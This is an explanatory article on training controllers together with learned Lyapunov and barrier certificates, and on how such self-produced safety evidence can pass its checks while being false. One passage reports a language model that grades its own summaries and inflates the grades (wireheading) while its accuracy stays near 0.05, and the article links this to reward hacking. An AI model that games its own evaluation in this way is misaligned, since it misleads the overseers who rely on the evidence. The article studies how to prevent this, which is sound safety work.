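# Risks when an AI system learns both its behaviour and the evidence that it is safe

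## What does it mean for a system to learn its own safety evidence?

Machine learning adjusts a program's parameters until it scores well on some measure. Normally, people train the program first and then collect evidence about whether its actions are safe, by running tests or analysing the program mathematically. In some systems, a single training process adjusts both the behaviour and the evidence that the behaviour is safe. Behaviour and evidence produced by the same training process are *co-trained*.

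One example comes from control engineering, where a *controller*, or policy, is a function that chooses an action from the current state of a system. A drone's controller, for instance, might read its height, tilt and speed and set the thrust of its rotors. In *Neural Lyapunov Control*, Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020) trained controllers for tasks such as landing a drone and balancing a jointed robot. With each controller they trained a neural network to serve as its *certificate*, a function or proof that, if it meets stated conditions, establishes that a system has some property. Here the property was stability, meaning that the machine settles at its target and stays there. Engineers used to design such certificates by hand, which took "a good deal of intuition and luck", according to the survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022). Training the controller and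 certificate together is now the common scheme in this line of work, according to *PolarNet* (2026), which proposes a design for the certificate network.

In the other example, from Africa and Ting's (2025) *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, a language model summarised news articles in one sentence and then graded each summary from 0 to 1. Training used this grade as the reward, so it strengthened whatever outputs led to a high grade. The grade rose to about 0.95, while the measured accuracy of the summaries stayed near 0.05.

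Both systems produce their own evidence, but these grades deserved no confidence, while a learned certificate can deserve complete confidence. Breaking a safety argument into its parts helps explain the difference.

### The five parts of a safety argument

Industries such as nuclear power and aviation present the evidence about a dangerous system in a *safety case*. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe this as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. They criticise one framework for AI safety cases because it attaches evidence directly to a claim without the argument that should connect them. They also warn of "paper safety", where the document is used only to rubber-stamp a decision.

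Formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines, divides the parts slightly differently. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes a verifier that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to prove. It outputs yes or no. A no usually comes with a *counterexample*, a state or input at which the property fails, and some tools supply a certificate with a yes. Together, the two traditions suggest five parts worth keeping separate.

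| Part | Controller with a certificate | Language model that grades itself |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The machine settles at its target from every state in a stated region | The summary is good |
| Model of the world | The equations of motion | The training articles, taken as typical of later ones |
| Behaviour | The controller | The summary |
| Evidence | The learned certificate | The grade |
| Check | A solver that searches the region for violations | None: the grade goes straight into the reward |

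Checking a claim requires a *specification*, an exact statement of what someone wants to prove, including what counts as unsafe. The controller's claim can be expressed mathematically with little loss of meaning, but "the summary is good" cannot, and broader safety claims are harder still. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers the requirement that an AI system never take an action that harms a person. A formal version would need definitions of harm and causation. It would also need a model of the world, because harm depends on what an output leads to.

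How much to trust the evidence depends on which of the five parts training can change. Usually training changes only the behaviour, and testers supply the evidence separately. In co-training, the evidence is learned too. Some methods also learn the model of the world. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) estimates the equations of motion from recorded data, then builds both the controller and the certificate on that estimate. The check can also be a trained network. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies verifiers that learn, and contrasts them with the fixed, hand-written verifiers of earlier work. Even the claim can be learned, when a program uses human data to infer what people want, although Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most such data leave the goal ambiguous even in unlimited quantity.

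Letting training shape the evidence is less risky than letting it change the check or the claim, because a false certificate must still pass a check that training cannot change. If training can alter the check or the claim, a failure can disappear because the standard changed, so an outsider can learn very little from a high score.

### Lyapunov functions and barrier functions

The certificate in the controller example is a *Lyapunov function*, an idea more than a century old. A simple example is the height of a ball rolling down inside a bowl of thick oil, so slowly that it never climbs the far side. Measured from the lowest point of the bowl, the height is zero at the bottom, positive everywhere else, and falling whenever the ball is away from the bottom. We can therefore tell that the ball will end up at the bottom without calculating its path.

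A Lyapunov function V does the work of height for other systems. It assigns a number to every state x. Put the target, a state at which the controlled system can rest, at x = 0, and let dx/dt = f(x, u(x)) describe how the state moves when the controller u chooses the action. Over a region D, the conditions are:

- V(0) = 0
- V(x) > 0 for every other x in D
- dV/dt = ∇V(x) · f(x, u(x)) < 0 for every other x in D

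The gradient ∇V measures how steeply V rises in each direction, so the third line gives the rate at which V changes as the system moves. Dawson and colleagues suggest thinking of V as a generalised energy that the system keeps losing. If all three conditions hold, every path that starts close enough to the target ends there. If all the states with V(x) ≤ β lie inside D for some level β, those states are close enough, because a path that starts among them cannot leave without V rising. They therefore belong to the *region of attraction*, the set of starting states from which the system is sure to reach its target.

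Reaching the target is not yet safety. As Chang and colleagues note, a system can satisfy the Lyapunov conditions and still swing a long way out before it comes back. In the bowl, there might be a hole in the side on the ball's way down. A *barrier function* h addresses this by drawing a boundary, h(x) = 0, between the permitted starting states, where h(x) ≤ 0, and the unsafe states, where h(x) > 0. (Some authors reverse the signs.) The condition that keeps the system from crossing is

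dh/dt ≤ −α(h(x)) for every state x,

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. On the boundary the right-hand side is zero, so h cannot rise there. Further inside, h may rise, but the permitted rate shrinks as the boundary approaches. The ball may roll around within the boundary for ever, since a barrier function proves nothing about where it stops. A Lyapunov function yields barriers as a by-product: each level of V is a contour line on the side of the bowl, which the ball can cross only on its way down.

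### What it means to game the evidence

Both definitions contain the words "for every state", and a training process visits only a sample of states. A small example shows what can go wrong. Take a system whose state is a single number x, and suppose that under some controller it moves according to dx/dt = −x + x³. Someone claims that it settles at zero from every start between −2 and 2, and offers V(x) = x² as the certificate. Then

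dV/dt = 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²).

Between −1 and 1 this is negative everywhere except at zero, as the definition requires. At x = 1.5 it is about +5.6, so 1.5 is a counterexample. The claim itself also fails there, because a state that starts at 1.5 moves away from zero and never returns. In other cases a counterexample refutes only the certificate, and a different V might still prove that the controller works. If a test samples only states between −0.9 and 0.9, it finds no violations and the result is a perfect score.

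Evidence is *gamed* when it passes its check while the claim it supports is false. Gaming does not require intent, and the example involves none. Training keeps the changes that improve a score. If some controllers with false certificates already reach the best possible score, training can settle on one of them, because no further change would improve the score. This can happen whenever a process optimises against a check that is weaker than the claim. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the general effect as Goodhart's law, in which a stand-in for the real goal may track it well in ordinary conditions but stop doing so once the stand-in becomes the target.

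Optimising a controller to pass a test also weakens the evidence that passing provides. If a finished controller behaves well at a thousand random states, the result is informative about the remaining states, because nobody chose the controller to suit those thousand. The result is much weaker evidence if training adjusted the controller until it passed at exactly those states.

The self-grading model is the limiting case, in which the check has no connection to the claim. If honest grading earns an average of at most r per round, with r below 1, then always giving a grade of 1 earns at least 1 − r more per round, however bad the summaries are. Africa and Ting call this wireheading, where a system interferes with the measurement itself. They distinguish it from other reward hacking, where the measurement works as designed but captures the goal poorly. The distinction matters for the remedy,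 but the result is the same for someone deciding whether to rely on the evidence, so "gamed" covers both here.

### Evidence from an untrusted author

A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a false claim, and *complete* if it accepts every true one. Neither property is enough alone, because a useless checker that rejects everything is sound and a dangerous one that accepts everything is complete. Soundness matters more for safety because it rules out gaming of the exact claim being checked, while incompleteness wastes effort by rejecting good systems.

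The definition of an *interactive proof*, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover before accepting a claim, includes both soundness and completeness. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that for *self-proving models*, trained models that must convince a fixed verifier of each answer, soundness must hold against every possible prover, while researchers measure the model's success at convincing the verifier only over typical inputs. This asymmetry suits learned evidence because training searches through many provers, and a verifier that resists only typical ones offers little protection against the one training selects. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) separates correctness from "checkability" because a model may get some problems wrong and still give sound, checkable proofs on others.

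Computer scientists put this to practical use in the 1990s. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, wanted an operating system to run a stranger's code inside its kernel, the privileged core where a faulty program can damage everything else. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, set out the technical details in 1997. The method works as follows:

1. The code consumer publishes a safety policy, which states for example what memory a program may read.
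2. The code producer writes the program and attaches a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The consumer computes, from the code it actually received, the statement that needs proving, and runs a small validator to see whether the attached proof establishes it.

If the proof passes, the program runs without further safety checks. If an attacker alters the code or the proof, validation will usually fail, and if it still succeeds, the altered program is also safe. The consumer has to trust the validator and the policy, but does not have to trust the producer.

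Of the five parts, the producer controls the behaviour and the evidence, which are also the two that co-training controls. The consumer controls the claim and the check. Co-training is therefore not a flaw in itself, as long as something outside the training process keeps the other parts fixed.

*Certifying algorithms* apply the same idea to single answers. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, define one as an algorithm that takes an input x and returns an answer y with a *witness* w, an easily checked proof that y is correct for x. Their first example is deciding whether the points in a network of points and lines can be coloured red or green so that each line joins a red point to a green one. An ordinary program returns only yes or no, which the user must trust. A certifying program that answers yes also returns a colouring, which the checker verifies by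 looking at each line once. If it answers no, it returns a closed loop with an odd number of lines. This proves that no such colouring exists, because colours would have to alternate around the loop, which is impossible when the number of lines is odd. The user can check this without knowing how the program found the loop or that every network that fails the test contains one.

McConnell and colleagues trace the practice back to a partial check on multiplication in al-Khwarizmi's book on algebra. Its modern use began when a faulty routine in LEDA, a software library, convinced Mehlhorn and Näher that algorithmic libraries should be designed to return witnesses.

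All of this relies on proofs being hard to find and easy to check. Necula calls this difference in difficulty a belief, though long experience supports it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare it to the difference between finding a needle in a haystack and recognising one, and note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a formal proof. *Provably safe systems* (2023) argues that mathematical proof is the best available means of controlling very capable AI, because no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood. If the checker is sound, a proof it accepts does establish the statement proved, but that may not be the right statement to prove. ARIA, a British public research funder, is putting £22m through its *Safeguarded AI* programme into eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware.

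The controller and the self-graded model fit the scheme less neatly than a coloured network does. Checking an odd loop takes one walk around it, but checking a Lyapunov function means searching infinitely many states for a violation. Chang and colleagues classify this task as NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Even if the search rules out violations, the proof covers only the equations of motion that someone wrote down or estimated. The self-assigned grade has no witness. For any system that learns its own safety evidence, we therefore need to find out when the evidence can be gamed and which checks prevent that.

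## How are a controller and its certificate trained together?

According to Dawson and colleagues, the first method to learn a controller and its certificate at the same time was Neural Lyapunov Control, which Chang and colleagues presented in 2019. Older methods usually fixed one of the two and searched for the other, because the third Lyapunov condition, ∇V(x) · f(x, u(x)) < 0, multiplies the slope of the certificate by a motion that depends on the controller.

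*Sum-of-squares programming*, a leading older method, searches for certificates among polynomials. If the controller is fixed, the search is a convex optimisation problem, so a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall. Searching for the controller at the same time makes the problem non-convex, because the two unknowns are multiplied together, and Dawson and colleagues report that the search then often runs into numerical trouble. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, still works on non-convex problems, but it may miss a solution that exists.

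### The loss

Training needs a *loss*, a number that gets smaller as the result gets better. Chang and colleagues use one they call the Lyapunov risk. For N sampled states x₁, …, x_N it is

L = V(0)² + (1/N) Σ [ max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, dV/dt at xᵢ) ].

There is one term for each Lyapunov condition:

- V(0)² is zero only if V is zero at the target.
- max(0, −V(xᵢ)) adds a penalty wherever V is negative, equal to the size of the shortfall.
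- max(0, dV/dt) adds a penalty wherever V rises as the system moves, equal to the rate of the rise.

The last two terms are also zero when V or dV/dt is exactly zero, which the definition forbids away from the target.

What the designer really wants is the solution of a harder, *minimax* problem: choose V and u so as to minimise the largest violation anywhere in the region D,

min over V and u of max over x in D of [ max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, dV/dt at x) + V(0)² ].

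Finding the worst state in D takes a lot of computation, so the loss averages over the sample instead. Gradient descent then repeatedly changes the parameters of both V and u in the direction that reduces this average fastest.

Chang and colleagues represent V with a neural network built from smooth functions, because calculating dV/dt requires V to have a slope at every state. The controller u is almost always a linear function of the state. V can start from random values, but training rarely produces a good controller from a random start, so u starts from the *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR). This standard method approximates the motion near the target with linear equations and calculates the best controller for them.

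### A worked example

Consider a system with a single state variable that moves according to dx/dt = x + u. Without control, any x other than zero runs away from zero. Let the controller be u = −kx and the candidate certificate V = ax², so that training has two numbers to adjust, k and a. The controlled system moves according to dx/dt = (1 − k)x, which gives

dV/dt = 2ax · (1 − k)x = 2a(1 − k)x².

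The certificate is valid only if a is positive and k is greater than 1.

Suppose training starts at a = 1 and k = 0.5 with one sample, x = 1. V(0) is always zero and a is positive, so only the last term of the loss contributes, and L = 2a(1 − k). The slope of L is −2a with respect to k and 2(1 − k) with respect to a. With a step size of 0.1, each step therefore adds 0.2a to k and subtracts 0.2(1 − k) from a.

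| Steps taken | a | k | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.816 | 1.048 | 0 |

After three steps the pair is valid, with dV/dt ≈ −0.078x². One sample was enough because dV/dt has the same sign at every nonzero x, which is rarely true of nonlinear systems.

Each step raised k and lowered a. Both changes reduce the loss, but only raising k improves the controller. Lowering a just flattens the certificate, so V rises more slowly along the same path. In this run k passed 1 while a was still well above zero, but from some other starting values a reaches zero first.

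### Searching for counterexamples

A zero loss covers only the sampled states, so Chang and colleagues alternate between a *learner*, which trains V and u, and a *falsifier*, which searches for states where the result fails:

1. The learner starts from a random sample of states and reduces the loss by gradient descent until it settles.
2. The falsifier searches the whole region, apart from a tiny ball around the target, for a state where V ≤ 0 or dV/dt ≥ 0. It uses an *SMT solver*, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a logical formula with arithmetic.
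3. If the solver returns a counterexample, that state joins the sample and the learner resumes.
4. If the solver proves that there is none, the procedure stops.

Adding counterexamples shifts the average towards the worst states, which brings the loss closer to the minimax problem. The new states need no labels, since the loss calculates the violation at any state from the equations of motion. But correcting one violation may create another elsewhere, so the loop may never end.

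The designer can also encourage a larger region of attraction by adding the average of ‖xᵢ‖ − αV(xᵢ) to the loss, where ‖xᵢ‖ is the distance from the target and α is an adjustable weight. Training cannot change the distances, so it can lower this term only by raising the average value of V at the sampled states. In the worked example, the term would push a upwards, counteracting the flattening. Dawson and colleagues warn that a network can overfit to such an extra term and violate the certificate conditions as a result.

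### The 2019 results

Chang and colleagues reported run times for four control problems. The paper prints no unit for the times, which are presumably in seconds.

| Task | State variables | Learning time | Solver time | Samples | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing an inverted pendulum | 2 | 25.5 | 0.6 | 500 | 430 |
| Steering a vehicle along a path | 2 | 36.3 | 0.2 | 500 | 610 |
| Landing a hovering aircraft (ducted fan) | 6 | 1,455 | 51 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
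| Balancing a two-link robot | 4 | 6,000 | 458 | 1,000 | 4,000 |

The regions of attraction were 300% to 600% larger than those from LQR. For the pendulum, the solver confirmed the conditions out to a distance of 6 from the target, measured in angle and angular velocity together. For the aircraft and the robot, the solver confirmed only a slightly relaxed version of the conditions, which Chang and colleagues adopted after training had settled, to avoid numerical problems in the solver.

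### Why train them together?

In the worked example, nobody specified a value for k. Training increased k because V was rising along the system's path, so the certificate provided the training signal for the controller. Dawson and colleagues call this self-supervised learning because it requires no human labels or demonstrations of good control.

Joint training also makes it more likely that a proof will exist. A controller trained alone may work well but have no certificate simple enough for a network of the chosen size to represent. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies* that a barrier function learned first, without regard to the controller, may stop being valid when the controller is added. In joint training, the loss penalises a controller that the current certificate cannot cover, which steers the search towards behaviour that can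 be proved safe.

Learning the certificate along with the controller may gain nothing if the certificate's network is poorly suited to the task. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) compared five kinds of learned certificate with a fixed quadratic one, for which they trained only the controller. They ran each combination five times on a pendulum and a path-following vehicle. Before they enlarged the verified region, four of the five learned certificates gave smaller regions of attraction on average than the fixed one on both systems. The fifth gave larger regions, and on the pendulum its average area was 132, against 60 for the fixed certificate. When they extended the check beyond the states used in training, the fixed certificate did better on the vehicle, with 56 against 24 for the best learned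 one.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli found that joint training often fails from random starting values, even with a well-shaped certificate, because a random controller may make the system unstable. They therefore first train the controller to copy LQR, then train the certificate for that controller, and finally train both together.

### Imitation, reward, or the certificate alone

Dawson and colleagues distinguish three settings for joint training, according to what else the controller has to achieve:

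- **Imitation.** An expert controller already exists, and the loss includes a penalty for departing from its actions. The expert might be a planner that is too slow to run on a robot, which the network replaces with something faster.
- **Reward plus certificate.** The designer has no expert to copy but can score performance, for instance by speed or energy use. Reinforcement learning then trains the controller on this reward and the certificate loss together. Such algorithms usually assume that the equations of motion are unknown, so they have to estimate dV/dt from observed paths.
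- **Certificate alone.** The controller has no other goal, as in the worked example and the 2019 experiments.

In the first two settings the total loss is a sum, so training can produce a controller that slightly violates the certificate conditions but imitates more closely or earns a higher reward. Using the certificate alone removes this trade-off, but then the loss does not penalise a safe controller that performs its task poorly.

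### Training with barrier functions

In *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020) trained a controller together with a barrier function h. Their controllers usually stayed safe but could be unstable. Among other remedies, they limited the size of the control actions and added a stability term to the loss.

Their running example is a car that drives at constant speed and has to follow a straight line by steering. It starts within 1 unit of the line and within about 11 degrees of the right heading. States more than 5 units away, or more than 90 degrees off course, are unsafe. The controller network has a single layer of 5 hidden units and the barrier network one of 10. The loss adds up three penalties over a grid of 65,536 points:

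- max(0, h + ε₁) at starting states, where h should be negative
- max(0, −h + ε₂) at unsafe states, where h should be positive
- max(0, dh/dt + ε₃) near the boundary h = 0, where h should be falling

The small positive numbers ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ are safety margins. They prevent a function that is zero everywhere from scoring perfectly, as it would under the Lyapunov risk. Few grid points lie exactly on the boundary, so the third penalty applies wherever h is within a fixed distance of zero. When the loss reaches zero, an SMT solver checks the conditions over the whole region.

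Jin and colleagues added a third network, training the controller together with a barrier function for safety and a Lyapunov-like function for reaching a set of goal states. They tested the method on pendulums, carts balancing poles, and drones. Their sampled barrier loss averages over the states before it discards negative values, a weakness that the loss used by Zhao and colleagues avoids. If h is −3 at one starting state and +1 at another, the second state violates the condition, but the average is −1 and the penalty is zero. Penalising each state separately would catch the violation.

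### Building the conditions into the network

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 tries to make some failures impossible, whatever parameter values training produces. Several designs guarantee V(0) = 0 and V(x) > 0 elsewhere, which leaves only the third condition to train and check. For instance, *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) writes V as a quadratic form whose coefficients vary with the state.

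*PolarNet* addresses a different problem, the shape of V. If V has several dips, as x² + sin²(πx) does, training may produce a controller that steers the system into the wrong one. At the bottom of that dip the state stops moving, so dV/dt is zero and the loss registers no violation. *PolarNet* defines V(x) = ‖Ψ(x)‖², where Ψ is a smooth, invertible network with Ψ(0) = 0. Such a V is a round bowl that Ψ has stretched and bent, and its only flat point is at the target.

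In one experiment, *PolarNet* replaces the certificate network in an existing method and changes nothing else. The original network learned a certificate with several dips, and simulated paths failed to reach the target. With the replacement, the controller stabilised the system over the whole region. The test system was designed to provoke the failure, so the experiment shows that it can happen but not how often. The new shape also doesn't prevent flattening, because V = ax² in the worked example still has only one flat point however small a becomes.

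A *Polyak-Łojasiewicz network* (PLNet) limits the flattening too, and it was the most successful learned certificate in the comparison by Ledesma Martin and Pauli. It keeps V between two quadratic bowls,

(μ²/2)‖x‖² ≤ V(x) ≤ (ν²/2)‖x‖²,

where the designer fixes μ and ν before training. With their value of μ = 0.5, a in the worked example could never fall below 0.125. The network also passed the solver at the first attempt in every pendulum run, whereas the other learned certificates needed at least five attempts on average.

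Pauli and Barreau (2026), in *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates*, change the loss as well. For each state they work out the smallest change to the system's motion that would make it descend the certificate at a required speed ω(x). The loss is the squared size of this change,

max(0, q · f + ω(x))²,

where f is the actual motion and q is the direction in which V rises fastest, scaled to length 1. Because of the scaling, the steepness of V drops out. In the worked example, the loss at x = 1 would be max(0, 1 − k + ω)², which does not contain a at all, so training could not reduce it by flattening V. Training also adjusts ω, but a fixed lower bound keeps it positive away from the target. The resulting guarantee still depends on a condition that someone must verify after training.

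### Training on whole regions

All these losses measure violations only at sampled points. Li, Zhong and colleagues (*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, 2026) note that training on counterexamples typically needs specially designed starting values and may produce networks that are hard to verify. Shi, Li and colleagues (*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, 2024) instead applied *certified training* to controllers and Lyapunov functions. They divide the region into boxes, calculate a guaranteed upper bound on the worst violation in each box, and train the networks to reduce these bounds. If a bound is too loose to be useful, the method splits the box. This is the original minimax problem with a guaranteed upper bound in place of the true maximum. For a drone moving in two dimensions, Li, Zhong and colleagues report that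 verification was five times faster after certified training than after training on counterexamples.

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) introduces a loss computed over sets of states. A loss of zero is a formal proof that the system is safe. The method trains only the barrier function, for a system whose behaviour is already fixed.

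### Larger systems

Every extra state variable makes the space to cover much larger. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) notes that in high dimensions the region of attraction fills a vanishingly small fraction of any box around it, so random samples almost always miss it. Its method uses the current certificate to guide sampling and expands the training region during training. Extra variables also make the certificate harder to check. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) guarantees that the certificate conditions hold over the whole region for systems with random disturbances, but has done so for at most five state variables.

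Dawson and colleagues cite a 2021 system that controls more than 1,000 agents, each acting on local information. Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, divide the problem in a similar way to reduce the amount of verification needed. Each vehicle in a platoon has its own Lyapunov and barrier functions. A vehicle's Lyapunov function may rise for a while if its neighbours' values are high, provided that a matrix describing these influences guarantees that all the values shrink together.

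One controller was first trained with reinforcement learning, then retrained to satisfy its certificates while staying close to its original actions. Its tracking error rose by about 12%, while its average time to collision, a measure of safety margin, improved by about 2%.

Training and verification took about 2,220 seconds for a platoon of 3 and 7,210 seconds for a platoon of 6, and did not finish for platoons of 30 or 300. Zhou and colleagues therefore reused the controllers and certificates from the platoon of 3 in the larger platoons, which took no extra training or verification time.

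The theorem given for this reuse, as stated, covers transfer from a larger platoon to a smaller one, which is the opposite direction. It requires each vehicle receiving a certificate to be matched with a different vehicle that already has one, and 300 vehicles cannot be matched this way with 3. To justify the reuse, a theorem would have to let many vehicles share the same certificate and prove that the larger matrix of influences still makes all the values shrink.

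## How can a certificate pass its training test and still be false?

Training aims for a loss of zero, but a certificate can reach that and still be false. It may be so flat that the loss has nothing to penalise, or it may fail at states outside the training sample.

### A certificate that is zero everywhere

Suppose V(x) = 0 for every state x. Then V(0)² and max(0, −V(x)) are both zero. Because V is constant, dV/dt = ∇V(x) · f(x, u(x)) is zero too. The Lyapunov risk is therefore zero for every sample, controller and system, however unstable. But this V does not prove stability, because the Lyapunov conditions require V to be strictly positive and dV/dt to be strictly negative away from the origin.

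Chang and colleagues point out that every true Lyapunov function has a loss of zero. A user would need the reverse to hold, but a function can have a loss of zero without being a true Lyapunov function.

Later losses had the same flaw. Jin and colleagues first wrote a barrier loss with a small margin at unsafe states, where the barrier function must be positive, but they left the margin out of the version that averages over samples. A barrier function that is zero everywhere then has zero loss, although it does not separate safe states from unsafe ones. Their Lyapunov-like function is the sum of the squared outputs of a network φ, so it cannot be negative, but its loss is also zero if φ outputs only zeros. Their check after training requires a margin at each test point, so it would reject both of these zero functions.

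### How training gets there

Training can reach a flat certificate from an ordinary starting point. One example uses the toy system from the previous section, with dx/dt = x + u, u = −kx and V = ax². The single sample x = 1 and the step size of 0.1 stay the same, but training starts at a = 0.1 and k = −2.

| Steps taken | a | k | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | −2 | 0.6 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −1.98 | 0.5 |
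| 2 | −0.4 | −1.98 | 0.4 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −1.98 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0 | −1.98 | 0 |

At the start, the slope of the loss is 6 with respect to a but only −0.2 with respect to k. The first step therefore cuts a by 0.6 and raises k by 0.02. Now V is negative and falls along the path, so only the penalty for a negative V remains, and that penalty does not depend on k. Five more steps raise a to zero, where training stops with a perfect score. The controller is then u = 1.98x, which gives dx/dt = 2.98x, so the state moves away from the target about three times as fast as it would with no control.

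The certificate would still flatten with less round numbers, though it might not land exactly on zero. With very small steps, a² − (1 − k)² stays constant while V is positive and rising, so k can reach 1 only if a starts larger than 1 − k. The successful run started with a = 1 and 1 − k = 0.5, whereas this one started with a = 0.1 and 1 − k = 3. Training changes the controller at a rate proportional to a, and flattens the certificate at a rate proportional to 1 − k. It is therefore most likely to flatten the certificate when the controller is bad, which is when a sound certificate matters most.

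Starting from LQR, as Chang and colleagues do, avoids the problem here. With equal weights on the state and the control, LQR gives k ≈ 2.41 for the toy system, so any positive a is valid from the beginning.

### Why counterexamples do not help

In the 2019 method, a certificate that is zero everywhere fails at every state the solver searches, so the solver rejects it and returns a counterexample. That state is added to the sample, but its loss is max(0, 0) + max(0, 0) = 0. The gradient is still zero, so the learner returns the same pair and the loop never ends. This wastes time but does no other harm as long as the solver makes the final decision. It becomes dangerous if someone skips the solver and relies on the loss.

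Adding more states earlier in the run would not help the toy system either. While V is positive and rising, a sample at x multiplies both slopes by x². So extra samples change how fast a and k move but not their joint direction, and a still reaches zero while k is close to −2.

### Ruling out flat certificates

One remedy is to require the certificate V to exceed zero by a margin. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* uses the penalty max(0, ε‖x‖² − V(x)), where ε is a small positive number. A certificate that is zero everywhere then has a loss of ε‖x‖² at each sampled state. The margin shrinks near the target because V has to be zero there.

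Other methods replace the function max(0, z) itself. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020) uses a *leaky ReLU*, which keeps a small slope when z is negative, so satisfying a condition more strongly still lowers the loss. *Hyperlyve* (2026) uses *softplus*, a smooth curve that is always above zero, so states that barely satisfy a condition still contribute a small loss.

A margin gives a flat certificate a nonzero loss, but training may still fail to find a good one. With ε = 0.1, the toy system has a loss of 0.1 at a = 0 and k = −1.98. Raising a slightly would reduce the positivity penalty, but it would add about six times as much to the penalty for a rising V, so training can stay stuck. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* describes a similar imbalance, in which the gradients from the decrease condition overwhelm those from the positivity condition.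 If ε is too large, the controller has to act so forcefully that training may diverge, and if it is too small, the system may return to its target slowly.

A second remedy is to build positivity into the network. Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, also define V as the sum of the squared outputs of a network φ, but restrict each layer of φ so that only a zero input produces a zero output. φ(x) can then be zero only at the target, so V is positive everywhere else. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* squares the values in the last hidden layer and gives them positive weights, which makes the positivity penalty negligible for most of training.

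Even a positive V can become too small to be useful. In the toy system, writing a = eᵇ and training b keeps a above zero. But from the same start, a falls to about 0.001 and the updates to k shrink with it, so training takes about 5,600 steps to find a working controller. If a can never fall below 0.125, the limit that the PLNet in the previous section would impose, each step adds at least 0.025 to k, and about 120 steps are enough.

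V can still have several dips. *PolarNet* argues that margins, counterexamples and a gradually expanding training region reduce this problem but do not eliminate it.

### Gaps between the samples

A well-shaped certificate can still fail between the sampled states, and the gaps grow quickly with the number of state variables.

Suppose a certificate fails inside a box that is one fifth as wide as the domain in every direction. With two state variables, the box fills 4% of the domain, and 10,000 uniform random samples would land in it about 400 times. With six, it fills (1/5)⁶, or 0.0064%. The expected number of hits is then 0.64, and the chance that every sample misses is

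(1 − 0.000064)^10,000 ≈ 53%.

The next table gives the chance of missing a bad box entirely when there are six state variables.

| Uniform samples | Box one fifth as wide | Box one tenth as wide |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 97% | 99.95% |
| 10,000 | 53% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 0.2% | 90% |

Jin and colleagues drew 500 samples from the whole state space for a drone with six state variables. Dawson and colleagues used 100,000 samples for a spacecraft, also with six state variables. That many samples would almost certainly reveal the larger box but probably not the smaller one.

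A margin can close the gaps if the samples are dense enough. The proof in *Lyapunov-Net* (2021) has three ingredients:

- At every sampled state x, dV/dt ≤ −γ‖x‖ for some positive γ.
- Every state y outside a small ball around the target lies within c‖x‖ of some sample x.
- Between any two states, dV/dt changes by at most M per unit of distance.

Moving from x to y can therefore raise dV/dt by at most Mc‖x‖, so dV/dt ≤ −(γ − Mc)‖x‖ at y. If c is smaller than γ/M, this bound is negative, and the decrease condition holds everywhere outside the ball.

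The number of samples needed soon becomes impractical as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose the margin is 0.1 and dV/dt changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. Every state must then lie within 0.1 of a sample. A regular grid needs 225 points to cover a square 2 units wide, but about 244 million to cover a six-dimensional cube of the same width. Dawson and colleagues add that M can be hard to estimate and that a guaranteed bound on it may be very loose.

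Jin and colleagues relied on this kind of argument with 500 test points and a margin of 0.0001. Any set of 500 points in that six-dimensional cube leaves some state more than half a unit from the nearest point. The margin therefore covers the states between points only if the tested condition changes by less than 0.0002 per unit of distance, which would make it almost constant.

### What clean samples establish

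Dawson and colleagues describe a training loss of zero as statistical evidence that the certificate is valid. Such evidence is much easier to interpret when it comes from fresh samples. If the certificate violates its conditions on a share p of the domain, the chance that n states drawn at random after training all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 10,000, this chance is below 5% when p exceeds about 0.03%. If all 10,000 states pass, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.03% of the domain violates the conditions.

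This bound holds for any number of state variables, but 0.03% is less reassuring when there are many. With two variables, a bad box could be 1.7% as wide as the domain, but with six it could be 26% as wide, larger than the box in the earlier example.

The calculation fails for samples used in training, because a flexible network could satisfy the conditions on those samples and violate them almost everywhere else. Repeated testing causes a milder version of the problem. If a designer trains twenty certificates, each just bad enough to have a 5% chance of passing a fresh test, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Planning for twenty tests in advance restores the 95% confidence but doubles the bound to about 0.06%.

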